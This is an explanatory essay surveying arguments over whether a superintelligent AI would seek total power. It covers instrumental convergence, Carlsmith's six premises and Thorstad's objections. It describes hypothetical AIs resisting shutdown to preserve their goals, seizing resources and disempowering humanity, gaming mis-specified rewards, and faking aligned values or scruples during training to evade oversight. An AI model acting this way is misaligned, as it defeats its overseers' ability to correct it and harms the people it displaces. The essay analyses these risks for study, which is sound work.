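# Would a superintelligent AI seek unlimited power, and would total control conflict with the claims of others?

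## What the question means

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Since the late 2000s, a number of computer scientists and philosophers have argued that such a system would try to gain control over its surroundings, almost whatever goal its makers gave it, and that humans could lose control of their future as a result. Other philosophers think the argument establishes far less. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a small group who expect human extinction by default, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and others who doubt that the risk is even that large.

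Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some comes from words that have both everyday and technical senses, such as "want", "power", "unlimited" and "claim".

### Utility and expected utility

Most of the arguments start from a model of choice used in economics and decision theory. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows what its action will lead to, so it also needs a probability for each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility by its own utility function.

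Suppose a chess program gets one unit of utility for every game it wins, and it is certain to win 100 games on its present computer. It could also try to take over a second computer. With probability 0.6 the attempt works and the program wins 200 games. Otherwise its owners catch it and switch it off, and it wins none. Staying put has an expected utility of 100. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120, so a program that maximises expected utility makes the attempt. If the probability of success drops to 0.4, the attempt has an expected utility of only 80 and the program stays put.

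We can also keep the world the same and change the utility function, so that 100 wins are worth 0.99 and 200 wins are worth 1. The program then gets nearly all the utility it can from a moderate number of wins. An attempt with a 0.6 chance of success has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.99 for doing nothing, so the program would make the attempt only if its chance of success were above 99%. A goal like this is satiable, meaning that modest resources satisfy it almost completely. The program is still a maximiser, because it maximises expected utility even though that utility levels off early.

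In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard reason for thinking an advanced AI would be a maximiser. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Adversaries can find such flaws and take money from whoever has them. An AI able to rewrite itself would want to remove every flaw of this kind, and an agent with none left behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), was less sure that this pressure is general, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility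 theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to ends, but gives four major challenges to it, including risk-aversion. That an advanced AI would be a maximiser is therefore an assumption, useful because it makes the arguments definite enough to judge right or wrong.

### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. If money stopped helping with theorems, the AI would no longer want it. Here, what an AI "wants" means what its choices aim at, without assuming that it is conscious or has humanlike desires.

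Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

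The answer depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether a being that was fully rational in some richer sense would see that certain goals are worthless. His thesis concerns only which goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce, and it does not imply that they could easily install the goal they intended.

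Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence. But they argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had the richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. They think such an AI would seek ethical coherence and might drop a pointless goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals this way. That is a fair reply to the claim that danger requires reflection, but it leaves open what a superintelligence that did reflect would conclude.

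According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, even if goals can vary this freely, we can still predict some of what a superintelligence with unknown goals would do, because very different final goals call for some of the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving oneself, protecting one's utility function from change, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In a lecture, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrated self-protection with a chess machine. The machine can't play chess when it is switched off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on. He applied the same reasoning to space, time,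 energy and matter. Having more of these helps with almost any goal, and nothing in a goal like playing chess gives the machine a reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Bostrom made the more guarded claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because having them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue something useful without one, as people do when they file a tax return.

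Bostrom also expected exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that others could trust its promises. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

### Power, and how much of it

Survival, money, knowledge and computers all increase what an agent can do, and later writers group them together as power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. An agent has more of it when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Neither definition includes what the agent wants. A driver with a full tank has more power in this sense than one with half a tank, wherever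 the two are going. It is harder to decide how to measure the width of a range of probabilities, and Tarsney alone offers four formal versions of the definition.

Absolute power, the top of the scale, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for a maximiser, because it can bring about whichever outcome it ranks highest. Tarsney regards absolute power as an idealisation that no real agent is likely to reach. He adds that coming close would be nearly as attractive, since a small shortfall in control reduces expected utility only slightly.

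Someone can have power over an outcome without having power over other people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that they would accept any other toppings a friend proposed. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If their tastes differed and they were stubborn, one person could be sure of getting anchovies only if the others were unable to stop it. Power would then be rivalrous, meaning that one side gains it only as another loses it. The losing side suffers disempowerment, the loss of the ability to shape what happens to it. Carlsmith worries that AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity.

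Two further terms describe one agent's supremacy over all others. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more tightly, as having an effective countermeasure to every move opponents could make. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

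A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that was self-enforcing everywhere. Bostrom stressed that a singleton need not manage everything. It might only keep the peace, hardly noticed from day to day, while many independent agents within it pursued their own goals. An agent can therefore be beyond challenge and still leave most outcomes to others, which is less than what people in this debate usually mean by total control.

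### Three questions that often pass for one

The question has three parts: whether the AI would want more power than it has, whether it would want all the power there is, and whether its getting that power would wrong or harm anyone else. It is easy to assume that a yes to one means a yes to the others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) uses an everyday example to show that someone can want more power without wanting all of it. Money helps with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He is even further from wanting world domination, and he thinks most people would find it unappealing and turn it down even if success were assured. Thorstad finds the same gap in Bostrom's statement of instrumental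 convergence, which moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to the claim that agents would pursue them. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad has scruples and a chess program has none, but a program can hold back without them. The program with the satiable goal does not try to take a second computer when its chance of success is 0.6, because the computer is worth almost nothing to it and it could lose everything in the attempt. If there were no danger, it would take the computer, because a hundredth of a unit is still a gain. Its restraint looks like human restraint from outside, but human restraint would hold even if success were certain.

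Harm is separate from either kind of wanting. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly even though the system has not tried to gain or keep power. An agent might also acquire enormous power and use it well. Tarsney leaves open the possibility that future AIs will have values close enough to human ones for any power they gain to be benign. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep their power, but he wants to avoid disempowerment imposed by AI systems. This suggests a difference between harming people and wronging them. A ruler who seizes a country and makes everyone in it richer may have left nobody worse off, but the citizens can still object that they were not consulted.

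### Two senses of "claim"

The "claims" that total control might conflict with can mean two things. A claim can be a rival demand for control that some agent will press. Two governments that send troops into the same valley both have claims on it in this sense, whoever is in the right. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who defended absolute sovereignty, began from people who want the same thing and cannot both have it. A claim can also be an entitlement, something an agent is owed. An agent can have either kind of claim without the other, since an orphaned infant is entitled to its parents' estate but cannot demand it, and a bandit can demand a stranger's money without being entitled to it.

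An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could end every rival demand, by defeating those who make it or by making resistance so hopeless that nobody tries. This would not change anyone's entitlements, if there are any. "There would be no conflict" could therefore be true of demands and false of entitlements in the same world. Whether rivals will fight is a strategic question, which depends on who is strong enough to press a demand and what they would risk by doing so. Those facts don't determine whether anyone is owed a share of control, which is an ethical question.

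### What "unlimited" can mean

No physical agent can have infinite resources. Bostrom writes of "unlimited resource acquisition", but he also describes its limit. A superintelligence without rivals would send self-copying probes in every direction, and the region it controlled would grow at some fraction of the speed of light. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant matter is steadily moving out of reach, and eventually the probes could reach nothing more. Such an agent would have vast but finite resources, and its pursuit of them would be unlimited in the sense that no amount would make it choose to stop.

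"Unlimited" can also mean "unchecked", with no other agent able to impose a limit. That describes a singleton, which might want little and might even bind itself by rules. An agent can also seek total control without having anything infinite to gain. In Tarsney's model, the number of possible outcomes is finite and every utility lies between 0 and 1, but absolute power still gives an agent the highest expected utility it can get.

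Researchers take three positions on this question. Those who follow Omohundro and Bostrom hold that an AI that maximises almost any final goal would, given the opportunity, keep gaining control until it reached physical limits or a stronger opponent stopped it, and so would come into conflict with everyone else who has a stake in the same resources. Sceptics such as Thorstad reply that AIs would not necessarily pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity just because power is useful. The third view, which Tarsney's results support, is that the answer depends on how likely the AI would be to gain near-total control if it tried, what it would lose in the attempt, and how well it could do otherwise.

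## The case that a maximising AI would want total control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of this case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, present it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) sets out the institute's position that a superintelligence whose goals have nothing to do with humans "will generally want to maximize its control over the future". Carlsmith reaches a more tentative conclusion, without assuming that the AI maximises utility.

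### From some power to all of it

Few people doubt that some power is useful for almost any goal, but this does not show that more would be useful to an agent that already has a great deal. For example, a loaf of bread is much more useful to a hungry person than to someone who already has a thousand loaves.

A maximiser will always want more power if, however much it already has, extra power does it no harm, brings it some gain, and the gain is greater than what the maximiser must give up to get it. If any of these conditions fails at some level of power, the maximiser stops there.

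Extra resources would seldom harm a superintelligence's goals, since it could leave any it did not need idle. Even a tiny gain could be reason enough to acquire more, because a maximiser weighs the gain against the effort and resources required, not against what it already has, as a contented person might. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, these requirements would fall to almost nothing. An AI that used self-copying probes would have to build only the first. Even an AI that cared only about a small region around its home planet could use distant matter for defences and for computers to plan the best use of that region.

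Impatience would not make the agent stop either. Suppose it discounts the future so heavily that resources arriving in a hundred million years are worth practically nothing to it today. The same discount applies to the resources it would use to send a probe at that time. So if sending the probe will be worthwhile then, the agent already has reason to plan on it today.

Bostrom makes these claims about a superintelligence without serious rivals. He grants that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if its technology uses too many resources, and that competitors may already have taken everything a latecomer could reach.

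### Goals that never run out of uses

Some goals have no natural end. Yudkowsky and Soares's usual example is an AI that wants as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Every extra tonne of titanium means more cubes, and the last tonne is worth as much to the AI as the first.

Few people expect a real AI to have a goal that simple. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that complicated goals make things worse. A diver who runs out of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but does not stockpile oxygen canisters on land. The same diver may also want to make the world better, and that desire has no obvious limit, so the diver's desires as a whole have no limit either.

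Suppose an AI has a hundred goals, and the output of one nuclear power station fully satisfies ninety-nine of them. The AI cares very little about the hundredth, but each additional star it controls satisfies that goal further. Once the other ninety-nine are secure, only the hundredth gives the AI a reason to prefer one option to another, so it uses everything else for that goal. A large set of goals probably contains at least one like this. If each goal had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that none of the hundred was would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

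This argument has two weak points. If expanding into space put the ninety-nine satisfied goals at risk, the AI would have to weigh them against a goal it barely cares about, and might well stay on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the ways a large, varied set of goals could leave an AI unsatisfied, but the same variety could give it more goals that expansion would damage, such as a preference for leaving certain things as they are.

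### A finished goal and the doubt that remains

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its designers told it to make as many as possible. Setting a fixed target might not solve the problem, because the AI could keep checking its count. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, the journalist Kathleen Miles asked Bostrom about an AI limited to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. He replied that it could recount the thousand paperclips, or build a more accurate counting device, perhaps one the size of a planet. In *Superintelligence* the target is one million, and the AI can never rule out that it has miscounted or that its memories are false.

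Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It has made the paperclips and is 99.9% sure that there are exactly one million. If it stops now, its expected utility is 0.999. If it keeps inspecting the paperclips, correcting mistakes and guarding the pile, it can become 99.99% sure, which raises its expected utility to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but the AI continues because its utility function gives no weight to the electricity and the warehouse it uses, or to the people who had other plans for them. Another round might take it to 99.999%, for a gain of 0.00009. Each round adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero.

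Counting its paperclips would help the AI only if it could act on the result. If it found that it had made 999,999 and had no wire left, it could not make the last one. As Bostrom notes, information that will never change a decision has no value in the standard model. To correct a mistake or prevent a loss, the AI would need materials, machines and control over anyone who might disturb the pile.

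Bostrom also says that the process would end if some other action had a higher expected utility. The simplest way to arrange this is to subtract utility for any further work. If the penalty is 0.002, continuing is worth 0.9999 − 0.002 = 0.9979, which is less than 0.999, so the AI stops. Any penalty above 0.001 would work, because the AI would gain only 0.001 by removing all its doubt.

A smaller penalty can fail if it doesn't cover work done by machines the AI builds. Suppose each round of the AI's own work lowers its score by 0.0005. One round leaves it with 0.9999 − 0.0005 = 0.9994, and a second would lose more than it gained. But the AI could instead use its one round to build a tireless machine that does all later checking and guarding. If the designers forgot to penalise the machine's work, the AI ends up with almost 1 − 0.0005 = 0.9995, so it builds the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares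 raise this objection to effort-avoiding AIs in *Can we just make it lazy?*, where they argue that a lazy superintelligence would have no qualms about creating a hard-working one.

A deadline also partly removes the incentive to seek control. If the utility function depends only on whether a million paperclips exist at midnight tonight, nothing the AI does tomorrow can affect its utility, so it has no reason to guard the paperclips after midnight. Until then it has the same reasons as before to seek control, but only a few hours to act on them. The AI could instead follow a rule of accepting any plan that is at least 99.9% likely to succeed. That would make it a satisficer, which settles for good enough, rather than a maximiser. The rule permits the AI to stop, but it also permits any plan for taking over the world that meets the same threshold.

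The utility function could also give weight to other people's interests, and in this example a very small weight would be enough to restrain the AI, because it has so little left to gain. Even with the same utility function, danger to the paperclips would restrain it too. If seizing more control had a 1% chance of provoking people into destroying the pile, the attempt would have an expected utility of at most 0.99, and the AI would do better to stop at 0.999. The argument from doubt therefore works only if seizing further control is extremely safe as well as useful.

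### Other agents

Unlike inanimate matter, other agents can resist an AI's plans. MIRI argues that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in its way are obstacles in the same sense as a wall. But people might also switch the AI off or change its goal. Even people who could do neither might build a second superintelligence with a different goal.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would act early because another laboratory might be about to finish a competitor, a deadline the AI does not set. They add that an AI would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, because every decision left to someone else could go wrong. An AI could gather a great deal of matter and still leave people free to interfere. If it wants to be as sure as possible of the outcome, it has to remove that freedom, which brings it close to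 what Tarsney calls absolute power. Several superintelligences might agree to share what they could reach, but they would then have a common reason to keep newcomers out.

Carlsmith describes an experiment in which something similar happened on a small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight. They had little use for the ramps themselves, but they learned to take them and lock them away, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' walls. Carlsmith is unsure how much planning this involved. The rules also made the two teams opponents from the start, whereas it is disputed whether an AI and humanity would be opponents.

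Bostrom says that an AI that thinks there may be other powerful superintelligences would face strategic considerations we do not fully understand, and that these could significantly qualify his conclusions.

### Costs to others

The three reasons so far explain why an AI might gain from more control, but not why it would ignore the harm this did to others. A maximiser takes account only of what its utility function includes, so it would ignore this harm unless the function covered it. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) points out that an AI would not automatically have either a human lust for power or a human sense of fairness or compassion.

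Even a goal that mentions people may lead an AI to act against their wishes. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this by being helpful and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. The sponsor would object, but the goal covers only the sponsor's happiness.

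MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a building site. An AI could use the air, water and sunlight that people need, and the waste heat from rapidly multiplying factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI rejects the hope that trade would protect us. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but MIRI argues that this does not protect the weaker party when the stronger would gain more by overpowering it. People did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived. The essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes the same point about Europeans who reached the Americas, who did not necessarily stand to gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

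In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is probably an illusion to hope that an AI with galaxies to spare would care about people just enough to treat them well. An AI could "care" by granting every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or by holding people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They argue that a rushed project is unlikely to produce the right kind of caring, not that building it is impossible.

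By definition, a maximiser ignores costs its utility function leaves out, but whether developers would leave them out is an open question. Developers deliberately train AI systems to take account of human interests, so this part of the case depends on MIRI's much more contestable view that such training shapes what a system does without reliably shaping what it aims at.

### Why a real system might resemble a maximiser

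A language model that writes a poem on request has no obvious lasting goal. MIRI expects more capable systems to have one because of the work people want from them. A project that takes months will run into surprises, such as a failed supplier or an unexpected test result. To finish it, a system has to anticipate obstacles, change its plans and keep pursuing the same goal. Training that rewards success on long, hard tasks will therefore favour systems that do these things, whether or not anyone set out to build an agent. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which will abandon any plan but always plays to win. MIRI also cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned more than earlier language models and was more persistent.

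Stockfish is a better example of persistence than of unlimited ambition. It never tries to get a faster computer, because it models only the board. Carlsmith would say it lacks strategic awareness, meaning a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. A system that ran a company would need such a model. But Stockfish also stops when the game is over. Training on tasks with a clear end might produce systems that pursue each task persistently and then stop, and such systems would not need total control.

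Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this restraint would last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they argue that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a planning system than "push it a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". Developers could penalise excessive effort during training, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be a superficial fix that would fail in a system capable of curing cancer. They base this prediction on the research so far and admit that the underlying reason is hard to convey. They also think companies would not try very hard to instil restraint, because customers pay for agents that get things done.

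Carlsmith agrees about the demand for agents, and adds that developers may build them even if they don't want agents. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables. Similarly, training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate many jobs, and planning may also emerge in systems that developers trained for something else. But he warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. A company could automate a chief executive's planning with separate systems that propose plans, forecast earnings and judge whether a plan is legal. No single system would pursue the company's goals, but together they would still plan like an agent.

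### Whether a wiser mind would give up the goal

Many people doubt that a mind far cleverer than ours would spend eternity making paperclips. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this doubt. It argues that if moral realism is correct, some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks of them. A mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would surely discover that pleasure is one of these things and paperclips are not, and if it were rational, it would change its goal. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

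Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Orthogonality* with the example of a person who must sell titanium cubes to feed a family. This person may find cubes boring but will still work out how to make them efficiently, so the skill evidently does not depend on thinking cubes worthwhile. Another mind could use the same skill to make cubes for their own sake. It might understand ethics well enough to pass any exam, but it would still choose whichever actions led to the most cubes.

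Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out what the objection requires. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need some defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they are and also limited its intelligence. An AI that made paperclips for pay would have no such limit. It is hard to see why the two would differ in this way, so the reply is convincing about which minds are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, do not use the thesis to predict which minds training will produce.

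### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report does not depend on an AI that maximises anything. He breaks the worry into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they have strategic awareness.
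2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until more or less all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
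6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Carlsmith gave the first about 65% and all six together about 5%, which implies about 8% for the other five together. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. His conclusion also requires less than total control, because many AI systems could together disempower humanity without any one of them ruling the rest.

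MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon. The two figures measure different things, but they also reflect disagreement about whether developers can give an AI acceptable goals and how much time they will have to try. When *The Problem* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that it relied on a very fast transition to superintelligence, and estimated that three years with AIs near human level would cut the chance of a takeover by about two-thirds. A defender of the essay admitted that its passage on how quickly AIs overtake people was "decidedly hyperbolic". Another participant thought a slow transition would help little, because lessons learned from weaker AIs would still have to hold the first time an AI was strong enough to overpower humanity.

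Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. The faulty AI in his electrical-grid example might plan carefully but never consider plans that involve gaining power. He thinks this would be hard to arrange, since the AI would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was quite capable of seeing. But he also lists this step as one where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

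He takes seriously the objection that people are intelligent planners and mostly do not try to take over the world. He answers that trying would demand a lot from them and probably fail. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Thorstad thinks much of human restraint has nothing to do with the odds.

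## The case that wanting power does not become wanting all of it

If Carlsmith is right that people hold back from seeking total power mostly because the odds are against them, a superintelligence with much better odds would have much less reason to hold back. On Thorstad's view, better odds would change little for an AI that also cared about things besides power, so we need to know whether a superintelligence would care about other things.

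### Three claims in one thesis

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence tend to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would likely pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that predicting catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Yet Bales and colleagues, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo writing with Adam Bales all define instrumental convergence as some version of Goal Realization.

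The bank robbery example shows why Goal Pursuit needs its own argument. Goal Realization concerns whether money would help with each goal separately. But an agent has many goals, and a way of getting money that helps with one may damage another. Suppose the proceeds of a robbery would be worth 50 units to someone's various plans, and they would count the harm to the bank's staff and to the rule of law as a loss of 200. Money is as useful to this person as to anyone else, but the robbery would leave them 150 units worse off by their own standards.

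The more power an agent seeks, the more it usually has to sacrifice its other values. Its willingness to take a little power therefore doesn't show that it would take everything, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that these are not drawbacks for a maximiser whose utility function leaves them out. Thorstad could accept this, because he is objecting that nobody has shown that advanced AIs would be such maximisers.

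They can also reply that he asks them to prove too much. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", but Carlsmith's premises require only that some systems seek power and that the problem then grows. The desire for total control could be very rare among AIs and still be likely to appear in at least one of them. If developers build a thousand AIs, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting total control, the chance that at least one wants it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

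The calculation assumes that the systems are independent. If all thousand were copies of one model, the chance that any of them wanted control would be one in a thousand, but if one did, they all would. If only one AI wanted control, it would have to overcome the other 999 and the people they worked for. It could cause a catastrophe only if it were far ahead of the others or could recruit them.

### How much misalignment is enough

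Many writers use misalignment to argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In Thorstad's reconstruction, they first argue that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AIs, and then that these AIs would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Definitions of misalignment vary, but it roughly means having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view.

It would be surprising if AIs were not misaligned in that sense. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. But it would have no obvious reason to disempower humanity, so the argument needs a much stronger kind of misalignment. Thorstad suggests two kinds. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI gives far too little weight to the badness of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that the progress it could realistically make on that goal outweighs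 the badness of disempowerment.

For example, an AI that does cancer research might get 60 units of utility from the best results it could achieve with people in charge and 100 from what it could achieve with total control. If it counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000, a takeover is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, less than the 60 it gets with people in charge, so it leaves them in charge. If it underweights disempowerment and counts it as a loss of only 10, a takeover is worth 90 and the AI prefers it. The AI also prefers a takeover if the loss is 1,000 but it values research fifty times as much, because working under human control is then worth 3,000 and a takeover is worth 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000.

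Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in several ways, but thinks the known examples fall well short of either kind. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. One system was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block, so it turned that block on its end. An AI may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One learned to collect keys as well as to open chests with them, and when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, and Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

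In a more frightening hypothetical from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours, because that is the fastest way to test drugs. Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

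The exchange is good evidence against one version of the danger, in which an AI takes an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what the person wants. GPT-4o had no trouble understanding, though it was already outdated when Thorstad published his paper. The exchange is much weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do. GPT-4o had no laboratory or patients, and Thorstad had described the atrocity to it in plain words. An agent several months into a research project would have to notice for itself that a promising step was harmful, and then give it up. Thorstad also admits that an AI that wanted to disempower people would gain little by telling them.

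Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, reaches a similar conclusion in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by asking how far an AI's values could be from ours before the result was a disaster. She points out that people's values already differ, probably even after long reflection. A future run by an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than one run by other people. Grace adds that we don't know how close an AI's values must be to ours, so showing that they would be imperfect is not enough to show that the result would be a disaster.

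Yudkowsky has argued that small omissions from an AI's values can ruin everything. If we left out boredom, the best future by the AI's standards might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to a child drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose. People may make that sort of mistake when they try to write down human values, but systems that learn from many examples make different ones. For example, image generators trained on photographs almost never produce a face without a nose.

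Grace acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. A face generator has no reason to hide what it has learned, but an AI that understood it was in training might pretend to have the values its developers wanted until it was free to act on its own. Its real values could be almost anything. If training produces such AIs, we can't judge how close their values are to ours from the quality of their answers.

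Greater capability might also make things worse. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the forum contributor williawa (2026) agrees that present AIs are fairly safe, but thinks this is largely because they are bad at conceptual reasoning, the kind philosophers do about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. On this account, the AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and better reasoning would help them turn flawed goals into coherent plans. Thorstad expects the opposite, because he thinks more capable systems learn more accurately what people want. Both effects could occur together, with an AI becoming better at understanding its instructions and at working out what its own slightly different goals imply.

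### Scruples that do not depend on a price

In the cancer example, human disempowerment counted as a fixed loss. A large enough gain will outweigh any such loss, and for an AI whose goal has no natural limit, the gain may always become large enough. If each star it controls is worth one unit, then 1,001 stars outweigh a loss of 1,000 units. MIRI's argument about insatiable goals would therefore still apply to an AI that cared a good deal about people.

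Thorstad's own refusal to rob banks may not work like this. He says he occasionally bends his scruples but would not abandon them even for a great gain. An AI could likewise have motives that rule out certain actions instead of just making them less attractive. Philosophers call such motives deontological, as opposed to consequentialist motives, which concern only the outcomes of actions.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, bases much of his guarded hope on this distinction. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if an AI pursued long-term outcomes extremely hard, even minor flaws in its goals could be dangerous. But he thinks developers should try to build AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI needs to reject opportunities to go rogue whenever it actually gets them, but it doesn't need to want the same future as we do. Its reasons for rejecting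 them could be quite strange, as long as they worked. Similarly, image classifiers can make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would never fool a person, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses.

Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. If an AI with some long-term goals had scruples that ruled out one plan, it might look for the closest plan they allowed. For example, an AI that refused to lie to its operators might keep them from asking questions it didn't want to answer. An AI might also fake its scruples during training. Even sincere scruples might not carry over to situations unlike those in training, and developers would have to get this right the first time a failure could be catastrophic. Strange motives make the problem harder, because their effects in new cases are hard to predict.

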